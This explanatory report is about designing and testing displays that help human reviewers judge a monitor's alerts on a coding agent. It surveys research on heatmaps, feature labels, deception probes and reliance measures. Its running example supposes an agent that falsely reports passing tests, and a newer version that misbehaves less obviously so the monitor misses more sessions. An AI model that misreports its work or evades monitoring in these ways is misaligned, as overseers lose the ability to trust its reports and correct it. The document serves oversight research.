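The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 points, and the heatmaps recovered only about 2 of these. The 95% interval for that gain runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the experiment can't exclude a modest benefit, but it does show that heatmaps fell far short of restoring the lost accuracy. Two thirds of the clinicians didn't know that AI models could be systematically biased, so they had little reason to question a heatmap that highlighted the wrong area.

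*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that heatmaps also added little for specialists in a study of brain scans. AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, a further increase that was not significant.

### How experts misread interpretability tools

Training in machine learning doesn't prevent these mistakes. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed 11 data scientists as they used two popular tools that plot how much each input, such as a person's age, contributes to a model's predictions. The model in the interviews predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers then surveyed 197 more data scientists.

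The researchers had planted faults in the data. For 10% of the high earners, they had replaced the real age with the average, 38. The plots showed a spike at 38, which was a strong clue to the fault because there is no reason for incomes to jump at that age. One participant noticed the spike, couldn't explain it, and decided that it made sense because the tool showed it. In the survey, few data scientists could accurately describe what the plots showed. Kaur and colleagues concluded that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them.

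The plots were accurate. The mistake was to treat a description of the model as a description of the world, and a reviewer could easily do the same with highlighted words. Suppose the company's monitor has learned to associate the word "successfully" with false reports, because many false reports in its training data contained it. When the display highlights "successfully" in a transcript, an engineer would see a sign that the monitor relies on a shortcut and that the alert may be worthless, but a reviewer may think the highlighted word is the suspicious part of the transcript.

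Some highlights don't accurately describe the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing a trained image classifier's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and producing new heatmaps at each step. A heatmap that reflects what the model has learned should change as that learning disappears. Some methods passed, but the heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same until the researchers reached the lowest layers. These heatmaps tended to trace the outlines of objects, much as a simple edge detector does. A sharp outline around the right object looks convincing even when it comes mostly from the image and hardly depends on what the model has learned.

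A company can run this test on a monitor whose weights it controls, and should drop any highlighting that fails. Passing shows only that the highlights depend on the model, not that a reviewer will interpret them correctly.

### Feature labels and probe readings on new data

Some interpretability methods split a model's internal activations into thousands of features, each active on only some texts. To label a feature, a person or a language model reads the passages that activate it most and describes what they have in common. A display might then show that a feature labelled "deception" was active in a session.

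Such labels can depend on which passages the labeller read. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the language model BERT. A neuron's top sentences from one collection of text often shared an obvious theme, but its top sentences from another collection shared a different one. Someone who saw only one collection would have found its label convincing.

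Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested labels more directly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. GPT-4 had written labels for neurons in an older language model, and the researchers checked whether each neuron was active on text that fitted its label and inactive on other text. Even the labels with the highest scores had high error rates. When the researchers altered the neurons' activity, they found little or no evidence that the neurons affected the model's behaviour in the way their labels implied.

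More recent methods have similar problems. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applies the random-weights test to sparse autoencoders, a common tool for finding features. It reports that features from models with random weights could get automatic interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models. A high score for a label is therefore weak evidence that the feature reflects anything the model has learned. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported in 2025 that detectors of harmful requests did worse using only a few such features than using the raw activations, especially on kinds of request missing from the training data.

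Those detectors on raw activations, called probes, have a better record. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise deceptive answers by a large open model. With the false alarm rate set at 1% on ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses in the tests, but the researchers still judged this insufficient for a robust defence against deception. A probe that caught 48 of the company's 50 bad sessions and wrongly flagged 1% of the good ones would raise about 148 alerts, of which only 32% would be correct.

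Results on new data can also be much worse. One example is the averaging probe that missed nearly every attack hidden in a very long prompt. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) provides a broader test, with more than 70,000 lies and honest answers from four open models. Existing detectors, including probes, systematically missed certain kinds of lie, particularly where the transcript alone doesn't reveal whether the model lied. A reviewer would most like a probe's help in those cases.

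A display that reads "Deception: 0.94" presents the hoped-for meaning of the probe as an observation. A more accurate version would describe what the engineers trained the probe on and how its alerts have turned out:

> A probe scored this session higher than 99% of sessions that engineers had found to be good. We trained the probe on staged lies, not on coding sessions. In September 2026, 48 of its 148 alerts were correct. The highest-scoring passage is at lines 2,096 to 2,110.

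The last sentence is probably the most useful one for a reviewer, because it directs them to a passage they can check, unlike the internal reading itself. If the passage is harmless, the reviewer should search further before dismissing the alert, because a probe's highest score doesn't always fall on the words that matter.

### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

Despite these results, explanations may still work in some cases. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help when they let people verify the AI system's answer, but that most explanations in experiments don't. For example, people can check a solution to a maze in seconds if the route is drawn. If an explanation only highlights the positive words in a review, they still have to read the rest to check that the review is positive.

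*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which an AI system gave 731 people advice about mazes. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the advice much easier to check. They made little difference when the maze was easy enough to solve directly. On this account, people who accept advice without checking it are often making a reasonable trade between effort and accuracy, and a designer can change that trade, for example by making the advice easier to check.

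The company's high alerts show how this works. Of those alerts, 40% are false. Suppose that wrongly blocking a good session wastes 20 minutes of a programmer's time. Blocking without looking then wastes 0.4 × 20 = 8 minutes per alert on average. Reading the transcript takes 10 minutes, so a reviewer who cares only about time would block everything unread. If the display shows the agent's claim next to a list of its commands, a check might take one minute. It pays for itself if

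share of false alerts that the check exposes × 8 minutes > 1 minute

so it has to expose more than one false alert in eight. This assumes that the check never leads the reviewer to dismiss a correct alert. A short check that exposes nothing wastes a minute each time, however quick and easy it feels.

Most of the experiments fit the argument, though not all of them:

| Study | What people saw | Was it easier to check than the task? | Result when the AI was wrong |
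|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues, beer reviews | Highlighted words | No, a review took about 17 seconds | Accuracy fell |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Long explanations of exam and trivia answers | No, most people lacked the knowledge | More confidence, no better discrimination |
| Jain and colleagues | Quotations from the web | Yes, they saved people a search | No detectable harm |
| Cohen and colleagues, visual puzzles | Explanations in words | Probably not, people had to compare the words with the pattern | People corrected 16% of errors |
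| Cohen and colleagues, logic questions | Explanations in words | Probably, each step referred to the text | People corrected 48% of errors |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Heatmaps that pointed to irrelevant areas | Yes, for someone who knew what to look for | Little or no recovery |

The best result for written explanations comes from the logic questions. People who saw only the AI system's answer got 48.5% right and corrected 27.5% of the system's errors. Those who also saw an explanation by the language model ChatGPT-5 got 72.5% right, which was better than the system's own 60%. They corrected 47.5% of its errors and agreed with more of its correct answers. Each group had only 20 people, but the difference is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

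The argument does not easily explain another result from the same experiment. A group that saw explanations by human experts, taken from Bansal and colleagues, got only 55.5% right, even though these explanations were about the same logic questions and should have been as easy to compare with the text. One possible reason is that Bansal's team had written a short, plausible defence of every option, including the wrong ones, while a language model's defence of a wrong answer may contain more visible mistakes. If so, the benefit could shrink as models become better at defending wrong answers.

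Jabbour and colleagues' result is a different kind of exception. Clinicians could have seen from a glance at the heatmap that the model was using the wrong part of the X-ray, yet most of the damage remained. An easy check helps only if people know to make it and know what a failure would look like. A table like this one also risks circular reasoning, because it is easy to decide that an explanation was hard to check after learning that it didn't help. Only the maze experiments varied the effort of checking while keeping everything else the same.

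With that caution, the argument favours evidence that answers a specific question over a general account of why a session looks suspicious. For the false test report, the alert might read:

> The agent may have falsely reported its test results. Last month, 30 of the 50 alerts at this level were correct. The agent reported that all tests pass (line 2,104), but none of the 412 commands it ran matches a test command that we know of. Does the full list of commands contain a test run under another name?

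The reviewer learns from the question at the end what would make the alert false, which the clinicians with heatmaps had to work out for themselves. The monitor's written reasons can go behind a link that the reviewer opens after looking at the commands and forming a view. The reviewer can then use the reasons to find something they missed.

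## Testing a display with reviewers before use

The company has to give the display to reviewers and record what they do to find out whether ending an alert with a specific question helps them. The question should help, but heatmaps were also expected to help clinicians and did not.

### Why a few scenarios are not enough

A few scripted scenarios can be enough to test the display of a fixed instrument. For example, testers of a plant's new pressure display might simulate normal pressure, high pressure and a failed sensor, and watch whether operators respond correctly. The correct response to each reading is much the same every time, so operators who get it right in the simulator will probably get it right at work.

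The right response to a monitor's alert depends on whether the alert is correct, which the reviewer doesn't know in advance. If reviewers are tested only on a correct alert, a display that makes them block everything will pass, and if they are tested only on a false alert, a display that makes them dismiss everything will pass. Testing them on one of each catches these extremes but few smaller faults. With a display that leads people to accept 40% of false alerts, a reviewer still has a 60% chance of handling a single false alert correctly. The company needs to know how often reviewers accept correct alerts and how often they accept false ones, across a sample of the cases they will meet at work.

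### Comprehension, decisions, comparison

Comprehension questions come first because they take little time and can reveal a fault that would make the rest of the test pointless. The tester shows a reviewer an alert and asks what the monitor found, how many of 100 such alerts are correct, what would make this one false, and what a session without an alert means. The tester can often work out the cause of a wrong answer from the answer itself. A reviewer who says that 90 of 100 alerts are correct has probably seen the detection rate somewhere, and one who says 45 has read "45 of 244" without the total.

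Ten reviewers are enough to find common misunderstandings. If one reviewer in five would misread the alert, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten will misread it (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But even if all ten answer correctly, the misreading rate could still plausibly be as high as 26%. After changing the wording, the company needs new reviewers, because the first ten have already thought about the answers.

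People can understand a figure and still ignore it, so the next stage is to have reviewers decide real cases with known answers. They should have the same choices and the same access to the transcript as they have at work. The company has to decide beforehand how to score a choice such as "ask the programmer", which is neither acceptance nor dismissal.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice appropriately. In 20 of them, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI system's. This shows which answers the advice changed, but reviewers handling alerts don't normally form a view first, and doing so may make them more careful than usual. The company could instead have reviewers judge one batch of transcripts without the monitor's output and another batch with it. This keeps the task realistic and gives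 the average effect of the alerts, but it can't show which individual decisions changed.

The last stage compares the new display with the current one. A result such as "reviewers accepted 30% of false alerts" means little by itself because it depends on how hard the cases were, so the company should randomly assign reviewers to one display or the other and use the same cases for both. Training counts as part of the display in this test. King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counts training and labelling as part of a device's user interface. If the new display comes with half an hour of training, the other group should also get half an hour. Otherwise, the company won't know whether the display or the extra attention made the difference.

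The participants should be people who do the job. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were laypeople or crowd workers, and in almost half, the task was unrelated to their expertise.

Reviewers should practise before the test and get no feedback during it. In the dots experiment by Li and Steyvers, participants with standard confidence scores mistook 48% of the AI system's errors for correct answers at the start, but only 18% after 50 trials with immediate feedback. A test with feedback would measure how quickly people learn from being told the answer, and reviewers are rarely told the answer when they review alerts.

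### Choosing the cases

Seven of the 22 experiments simulated the AI system instead of using a real one. For example, Fregosi and colleagues scripted all the advice in their puzzle study and kept wrong or misleading advice out of the first three puzzles so that participants wouldn't distrust the system too soon. Scripting lets researchers control when errors appear, but a real monitor can be wrong on the first alert of the day. Invented errors may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Someone asked to write a false alert about test results might pick a session with an obvious test command, while the monitor's real false alerts may come from sessions where the agent ran its tests through an oddly named script.

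Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, showed people many model errors without inventing any. Their model classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake and was right 86% of the time. Each participant judged 16 reviews, which the researchers chose so that the model was right on half. Errors were therefore far more common than they would be in use.

The company has the opposite problem, because its monitor produces many false alerts and few correct ones. At a precision of 18.4%, it would need about 540 alerts to get 100 correct ones. Those alerts would come from about 22,000 sessions, which is more than two months of traffic, and would take 90 hours to read. Someone has to establish the right answer for each alert, though no single reviewer has to read them all.

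Positive cases are also scarce in radiology, so radiologists usually add more cases of disease to their tests. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* describes a study in which half of the 500 cases were malignant. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (2023) points out that changing only the share of diseased cases does not affect the detection rate, the false alarm rate or the AUROC. This is true of software with a fixed threshold, but people may change their threshold when the share of diseased cases changes.

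Suppose a reviewer tells correct alerts from false ones with a d′ of 2 and wants to make as few mistakes as possible. If half of the alerts in the test are correct, the reviewer should accept an alert whenever the transcript favours it at all, which means accepting 84% of correct alerts and 16% of false ones. The company's real queue has 199 false alerts for every 45 correct ones, so the reviewer should accept an alert there only when the transcript favours it by more than 4.4 to 1. That means accepting only 60% of correct alerts and 4% of false ones. A test in which half the alerts are correct would therefore overstate both acceptance rates.

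*Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* notes that radiology studies typically don't tell the people reading the scans how common the disease is among the test cases. A test of this display can't withhold the equivalent rate, because the display's purpose is to state how many alerts are correct. If the test raises precision to 50%, the line "45 of 244 alerts were correct" becomes false, and reviewers who believe it will do worse than those who ignore it. The company should keep precision close to its natural level if it can. Otherwise, it should change the line to match the test and use the results only to compare displays, not to predict how reviewers will perform at work.

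Missed sessions are too rare for a natural sample to test how much reviewers rely on the absence of a flag. Only 5 of the company's 9,756 unflagged sessions are bad, so a sample with 100 missed sessions would contain about 195,000 sessions. The test would have to mix known misses with good sessions at a much higher rate, which would probably make reviewers more suspicious than they are at work.

The test should have a realistic time limit, because reviewers who can use the display when they have unlimited time may not use it when they are rushed. The limit should preferably apply to a whole batch rather than to each alert, since a good display should help reviewers decide where to spend their time. For example, if reviewers have two hours for 25 alerts that would take over four hours to read in full, they have to choose what to read, and the company can see whether alert levels help them.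 The company should also record the time spent on each alert, because a display that improves decisions slightly but doubles the reading time may not be worth having.

### Discrimination and response bias

The simplest measures can mislead. Of the 22 experiments, 16 reported how often people's final decisions were correct, but a reviewer who dismissed every alert from the company's monitor would score 82% on this measure. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI system, but whether frequent agreement is good or bad depends on how often the system is right.

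For reviewers, d′ measures how well they tell correct alerts from false ones. A common measure of response bias, or how readily they accept alerts in general, is

c = −½ × (z(share of correct alerts accepted) + z(share of false alerts accepted))

where a negative value means that the reviewer leans towards accepting. Suppose the company tests two new displays:

| Display | Correct alerts accepted | False alerts accepted | d′ | c |
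|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| New display A | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| New display B | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0.00 |

Both new displays reduce the acceptance of false alerts by 10 points. Display A does this by helping reviewers tell true alerts from false ones, while Display B only makes them more cautious, which the company could probably have achieved by telling them to be stricter.

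Neither d′ nor c accounts for how serious each mistake is. Both rely on the usual assumption of two normal curves, and both are unstable for individual reviewers. A reviewer who sees five correct alerts may well accept all five, which makes d′ infinite. The company can avoid this by fitting one model to all reviewers together.

### Acceptance of right and wrong signals

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates, which require a first answer without advice:

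relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Relative AI reliance measures how often people take good advice, and relative self-reliance measures how often they reject bad advice. Both are 100% for someone who always recognises which advice to take. In an experiment with 199 participants, highlighting the words that had influenced the model raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 72% without highlights and 69% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Reporting the rates separately shows that people took more good advice without clearly taking more bad advice.

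For alerts, suppose reviewers first judge 100 sessions with correct alerts and 100 with false ones, without seeing the alerts. They recognise 60 of the bad sessions and clear 80 of the good ones. After seeing the alerts, they catch 20 of the 40 bad sessions they had missed, so relative AI reliance is 50%. They still clear 68 of the 80 good sessions they had cleared before, so relative self-reliance is 85%. The alerts correct 20 mistakes and cause 12 in this test, a net gain of 8. But at the same rates, the company's real mix of 45 correct and 199 false alerts would correct 9 mistakes and cause about 24. The company therefore needs to weight the two rates by how often each kind of alert occurs.

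The two rates also leave out every case where the reviewer and the monitor agree at the start. They therefore miss the display's benefit when a reviewer wrongly suspects a good session, the monitor also flags it, and the evidence shown with the alert changes the reviewer's mind.

### The benchmark of an ideal user

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people's results with those of an ideal user who has the same information. They define reliance as the probability of following the AI system when it disagrees with the person. They then divide how much worse people did than the ideal user into reliance loss, which comes from following the system too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

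The company has 50 high alerts, 30 of them correct, and 194 low alerts, 15 of them correct. Suppose reviewers have no time to read transcripts, would let every session through if there were no alerts, and get one point for each correct decision.

| Reviewer | Sessions blocked | Right decisions out of 244 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the alerts | None | 199 |
| Ideal user | 50 high | 209 |
| Group A | 50 high, 50 low | About 167 |
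| Group B | 30 high, 20 low | About 188 |

Group A blocks 100 sessions, which is too many, but no other choice of 100 based on the levels alone would do better. Its entire loss of 42 decisions is therefore reliance loss, and a clearer statement that most low alerts are false might help. Group B blocks the right number of sessions but chooses the wrong ones, so its loss of 21 decisions is all discrimination loss. This group needs levels that are easier to see or understand, and telling it to trust the monitor less would not fix the problem.

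Guo and colleagues reanalysed the law-school questions from an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who had suspected that participants relied too much on the AI system. Participants did follow the system too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment with hotel reviews, in which the AI system was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained almost nothing by also considering the participants' judgments, so the experiment had little chance of showing that people and AI do better together.

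A company can do this calculation before recruiting anyone. In the example, the levels can help reviewers who don't read transcripts make at most 10 more correct decisions out of 244. If the possible gain is too small to matter, the company can skip the test.

The benchmark is harder to calculate when reviewers read transcripts, because every transcript is different. An ideal user calculated from the test data would in effect know the answer to each case, so the benchmark would be too high. Guo and colleagues also calculate a lower version by grouping similar cases. The result also depends on how many points each decision is worth. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a missed database deletion should count for much more than a wrongly blocked change to a comment.

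### Why trust ratings are not a substitute

Questionnaires are quicker than any of these measures, and many of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked about trust or confidence. But trust is an attitude. People can follow advice they distrust, and they can trust a system mainly because it agrees with them. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to rate statements such as "the AI is trustworthy" on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.45 without highlighted words and 4.40 with them, so the ratings did not reflect the change in how people used good advice.

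Trust ratings also have no clear target, since an alert from the company's monitor deserves far less trust than the absence of one. A questionnaire may help explain a result, such as by showing that reviewers found a label insulting or confusing, but whether the display passes shouldn't depend on it.

### How many reviewers the test needs

Suppose reviewers accept 40% of false alerts with the current display, and the company wants to detect a fall to 30%. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none, and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of independent judgements it needs for each display is

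n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power.

Some reviewers accept alerts more readily than others, so 20 judgements by one person carry less information than 20 by different people. With a correlation of 0.1 between judgements by the same reviewer, the number of judgements needed grows by a factor of 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9, as it did for clustered test questions. The company then needs about 1,020 judgements per display, or 52 reviewers who each judge 20 false alerts. If the judgements were independent, 18 reviewers would be enough.

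| Correlation within a reviewer | Judgements per display | Reviewers per display |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 353 | 18 |
| 0.04 | About 620 | 32 |
| 0.1 | About 1,020 | 52 |
| 0.2 | About 1,690 | 85 |

The company should estimate the correlation in a pilot because it is hard to guess. Fregosi and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.04 for whether people's first answers to puzzles were right and 0.01 for their final answers, but a person's readiness to accept alerts may well be more consistent than their success at puzzles.

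Giving each reviewer more alerts does little to reduce the number of reviewers needed. With 40 false alerts each, the company would still need 44 reviewers per display, and no number of alerts would bring this below 36. Testing for a larger effect reduces the number much more, and 12 reviewers per display are enough to detect a fall from 40% to 20%.

Another way to reduce the number of reviewers needed is to have each one use both displays, with different alerts on each. If a reviewer's general readiness to accept alerts is the same with either display, it cancels out of the comparison, and 16 reviewers in total are enough. This works for a change of layout but not when reviewers learn something from the new display that affects how they use the old one. A reviewer who has learned from the new display that only 18% of alerts are correct will still know it when they use the old one.

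Even 16 reviewers may be too many for the company, whose 244 alerts a month take only about 41 hours to read. A test with 52 reviewers per display makes more sense for a supplier whose monitor many companies use.

### Reviewers and cases as samples

The calculation above treats the reviewers as a sample, but not the alerts. If all 104 reviewers judged the same 20 false alerts, adding more people would only show more precisely how people respond to those 20. Radiology's standard solution is the multi-reader, multi-case study, which treats both readers and cases as samples from larger populations. According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, the FDA generally requires a study with readers when a clinician has to interpret a device's output. The paper contrasts such a study with a survey of whether clinicians "like" a feature.

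In the most common design, every radiologist reads every case twice, once with the AI system and once without. The order is random, and the two readings are often at least a month apart so that the radiologists don't remember the cases. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, seven radiologists read X-rays in two rounds and served as their own controls.

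The analysis starts with one score, often the AUROC, for each reader under each condition. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, describe a widely used model that breaks the score down like this:

score = overall average + effect of the display + reader's skill + reader's own response to the display + error

When every reader uses both displays, differences in skill between readers cancel out of the comparison. It is still uncertain how much the benefit varies between readers and how much the result depends on the cases. Because everyone reads the same cases, a difficult set affects all the readers and their errors are correlated. Adding readers therefore can't fully make up for having too few cases.

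Hillis and Schartz use an earlier comparison of two kinds of MRI scan for detecting a tear in the aorta. To detect a difference of 0.05 in AUROC with 80% power, a new study with five readers would need this many cases:

| The result should hold for | Cases |
|---|---|
| Other readers and other cases | 213 |
| The same five readers and other cases | 126 |
| Other readers and the same cases | 166 |

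A study with five readers and 126 cases supports a claim only about those five readers. To support a claim about other readers as well, 134 cases would be enough with eight readers, but even 2,000 would not be enough with three. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for any result meant to apply to others. The case counts are specific to these scans, so a study of alert review would need its own pilot.

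Using a separate group of readers for each display requires more readers. In the same example, it takes 20 readers instead of eight, with about 135 cases. Testing a display that states the monitor's track record requires separate groups anyway, because reviewers can't forget what they have read.

Different reviewers can read different cases. The supplier could assemble 13 sets of 25 alerts, each with 20 false and 5 correct ones, which is close to the natural precision. Four reviewers using each display would read each set, so the test would need 52 reviewers per display. It would cover 260 false alerts and 65 correct ones, and each reviewer would read for about four hours. Because both displays would be tested on the same sets, the effect of an unusually hard set would largely cancel out when the displays are compared.

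### Usability validation in other fields

Makers of medical devices also run a different kind of test. Typical users try the device in realistic conditions while testers look for mistakes that could cause harm. The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors suggests at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. A test with 15 people has a 79% chance of revealing a mistake that one user in ten would make. Testers then investigate why each serious mistake happened. This works well for finding design faults, but 15 people are far too few to show that one display lowers the acceptance of false alerts from 40% to 30%.

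The FDA also treats these as separate questions for AI devices. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, has one appendix on validating performance and another on evaluating usability. Henry and Forton (2026), in *FDA's Human Factors Expectations AI-Enabled Software Functions*, describe its advice on human factors as fairly extensive, covering interface design and validation testing.

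Nuclear plants use more realistic tests. NUREG-0711, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide for reviewing human factors programmes, calls for "integrated system validation", in which trained crews work through simulated events with the complete control room. The testers set pass criteria beforehand and include events in which instruments or displays fail. This can reveal problems that no test of a single screen would find, such as two operators each assuming that the other has dealt with an alarm. But each run needs a whole crew and a simulator, so validation can cover only a limited number of events and can't give a precise error rate.

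A monitoring display should be tested with both scripted scenarios and a sample of cases. Scripted scenarios suit its validity status, because "not checked" is a fact about the session and the correct response is to run the monitor again. A handful of reviewers can show whether people notice the message and know what to do. Testing whether reviewers respond well to alerts that are usually false requires a sample of cases.

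### A pass criterion

The test produces several measures, and a team that has spent months on a display will be tempted to pick the one that looks best. The supplier should therefore write down what counts as success before the first reviewer starts. Its criterion might read:

> We will adopt the new display only if it meets four conditions. First, at least 42 of the 52 reviewers who use it must say that between 10 and 30 of every 100 alerts are correct. Second, reviewers must accept fewer false alerts with it than with the current display, and the 95% interval for the difference must exclude zero. Third, the 95% interval for the difference in correct alerts accepted must exclude a fall of more than 12 percentage points. Fourth, the median time per alert must be no longer than with the current display. The intervals will allow for each reviewer making several judgements. We will include alerts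 on which our engineers disagreed about the answer, and also report the results without them.

The third condition is a non-inferiority test, which checks that the new display is not worse by more than a stated margin. Finding "no significant fall" would not be enough, because a small test can easily miss a large fall.

The 12-point margin is based on the time lost to each mistake. Suppose, as before, that wrongly blocking a good session wastes 20 minutes and missing a bad one loses an hour. In a month with 199 false alerts and 45 correct ones, reviewers would save about 400 minutes if their acceptance rate for false alerts fell by 10 points, and lose about 320 minutes if their acceptance rate for correct alerts fell by 12 points. A display that only just met the third condition would therefore still save time overall, provided it achieved the 10-point fall for false alerts.

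If the new display really achieves that fall and loses no correct alerts, it has about an 80% chance of meeting each of these two conditions, but only about a two in three chance of meeting both. A supplier that could recruit more reviewers should therefore do so.

Suppose reviewers accept 31% of false alerts with the new display, down from 40%, and 74% of correct alerts, down from 80%. The interval for the first change is a fall of 2 to 16 points. With only five correct alerts per reviewer, the interval for the second runs from a fall of about 14 points to a rise of about 2. The new display therefore fails the third condition, although it would save time if the true changes matched the averages. If acceptance of correct alerts fell by 14 points, reviewers would lose about 380 minutes a month, slightly more than the 360 minutes saved on false alerts. The supplier should keep the current display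 for now and run a larger test with new reviewers, without changing the margin to fit the result.

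## Checking the display and its figures in operation

A display that passes its test can still become wrong in use. The September figure, "45 of 244 alerts were correct", describes that month's agent, monitor and mix of sessions, any of which can change in October.

### How the figures go out of date

If programmers start giving the agent easier tasks and only 25 of 10,000 sessions are bad, the monitor's precision falls from 18% to 10%.

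A change in the agent can be much harder to notice. Suppose a new version misbehaves as often as the old one but less obviously, so the monitor detects 60% of bad sessions instead of 90% and misses 20 a month instead of 5. It now raises about 229 alerts a month instead of 244, and 30 of them are correct instead of 45. Monthly counts of this size vary by about 16 by chance, and the fall in precision from 18% to 13% could also be chance.

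The monitor can also change without any decision by the company, if a supplier replaces the model behind it.

### When to measure again

A reasonable rule ties each new measurement to an event, with a time limit in case nothing seems to happen:

| Event | What to measure | On which sessions |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's model, prompt or threshold changes | Detection and false alarm rates, before the new version goes live | Sessions with known answers from earlier tests |
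| The agent gets a new model or new tools | Detection and false alarm rates | New sessions, including planted bad ones |
| A new kind of project joins the stream | The same rates for that kind of project, and overall precision | Sessions from those projects |
| The monthly alert count falls outside 213 to 275 | Precision, after looking for the cause | That month's alerts |
| Three months pass without any of these | Precision and missed cases | Recent alerts and unflagged sessions |

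The range of 213 to 275 is two standard deviations either side of 244, so about one month in 20 will fall outside it by chance. The choice of three months is a matter of judgement. An alert count of 229 is well inside the range, so a new agent needs its own test even if the count looks normal.

Old labeled sessions can be used to test a new monitor because their labels don't depend on which monitor reads them. But if engineers keep adjusting the monitor's prompt until it does well on those sessions, the results will overstate how well it performs, so the company should set some sessions aside for testing and not use them to adjust the prompt.

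For a new agent, the company needs repeatable tasks. *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents this way. Its researchers write tasks that resemble ordinary lab work and rerun them across agents, versions and prompts. The company could do the same with tasks that might lead an agent to claim it ran tests when it didn't.

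Until a new figure is ready, the display should keep the old one with its date and version, and add a notice that the agent has since changed. A week produces only about 57 alerts, and if 10 of them are correct, the 95% interval for precision is 10% to 30%.

### Better models that lead to worse decisions

Reviewers also learn where a monitor tends to be wrong, and an update can make that knowledge harmful. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, a short companion to their paper *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. Online workers sorted 150 objects as defective or sound with help from a simulated AI system. Accepting its recommendation earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead have the object checked perfectly, which earned nothing. The system was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed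 a pattern that workers could learn, such as being wrong about blue squares.

After 75 objects, the researchers replaced the system with one that was right 85% of the time. For some workers, the new system made no new kinds of error (it might now be wrong only about small blue squares, for example), and their results improved. For others, it made errors on objects that the old system had got right, and these workers did worse than those who had kept the less accurate system.

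A worker who has learned the pattern has the difficult 20% of objects checked and accepts the rest, earning an average of 3.2 cents per object. An update that adds no new errors leaves this average unchanged. In the worst case, where all of the new system's errors fall on objects the worker has learned to trust, the average drops to 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents until the worker notices.

Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score:

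compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

Researchers trained ordinary classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set raised the AUROC every time, but compatibility, the share of the old model's correct predictions that the new model also got right, was only 40% to 76%. Penalizing new errors during training made updates more compatible, and the first gains in compatibility reduced performance only slightly.

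A company can calculate the score for two versions of its monitor by running both on the same labelled sessions. The list of sessions that only the old version got right is more useful to reviewers than the score. If most of them are long sessions, the display can include the note "Version 3.3 raises more false alerts on long sessions than 3.2 did." Reviewers may need this kind of note more than Bansal's workers did, because the workers found out after every object whether they had been right.

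Later studies examine related questions but do not repeat this experiment. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023) tested whether people notice an unannounced model update. The 252 participants used face recognition to look for matches to portraits from the American Civil War. Each did eight searches, and software randomly chose the old or new model for each search. The new model was much better at ranking and finding matches, and returned an average of 20 results, compared with 378 for the old one.

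After each search, participants said whether the model had changed since the previous search. They were right 49% of the time, reporting a change in 57% of cases where the model had changed and 62% where it hadn't. They found 63% of the matches in their results with the new model, compared with 56% with the old one, and the share of their chosen matches that were correct stayed at about 81%. So this update did no harm, but participants benefited only slightly from a much better model.

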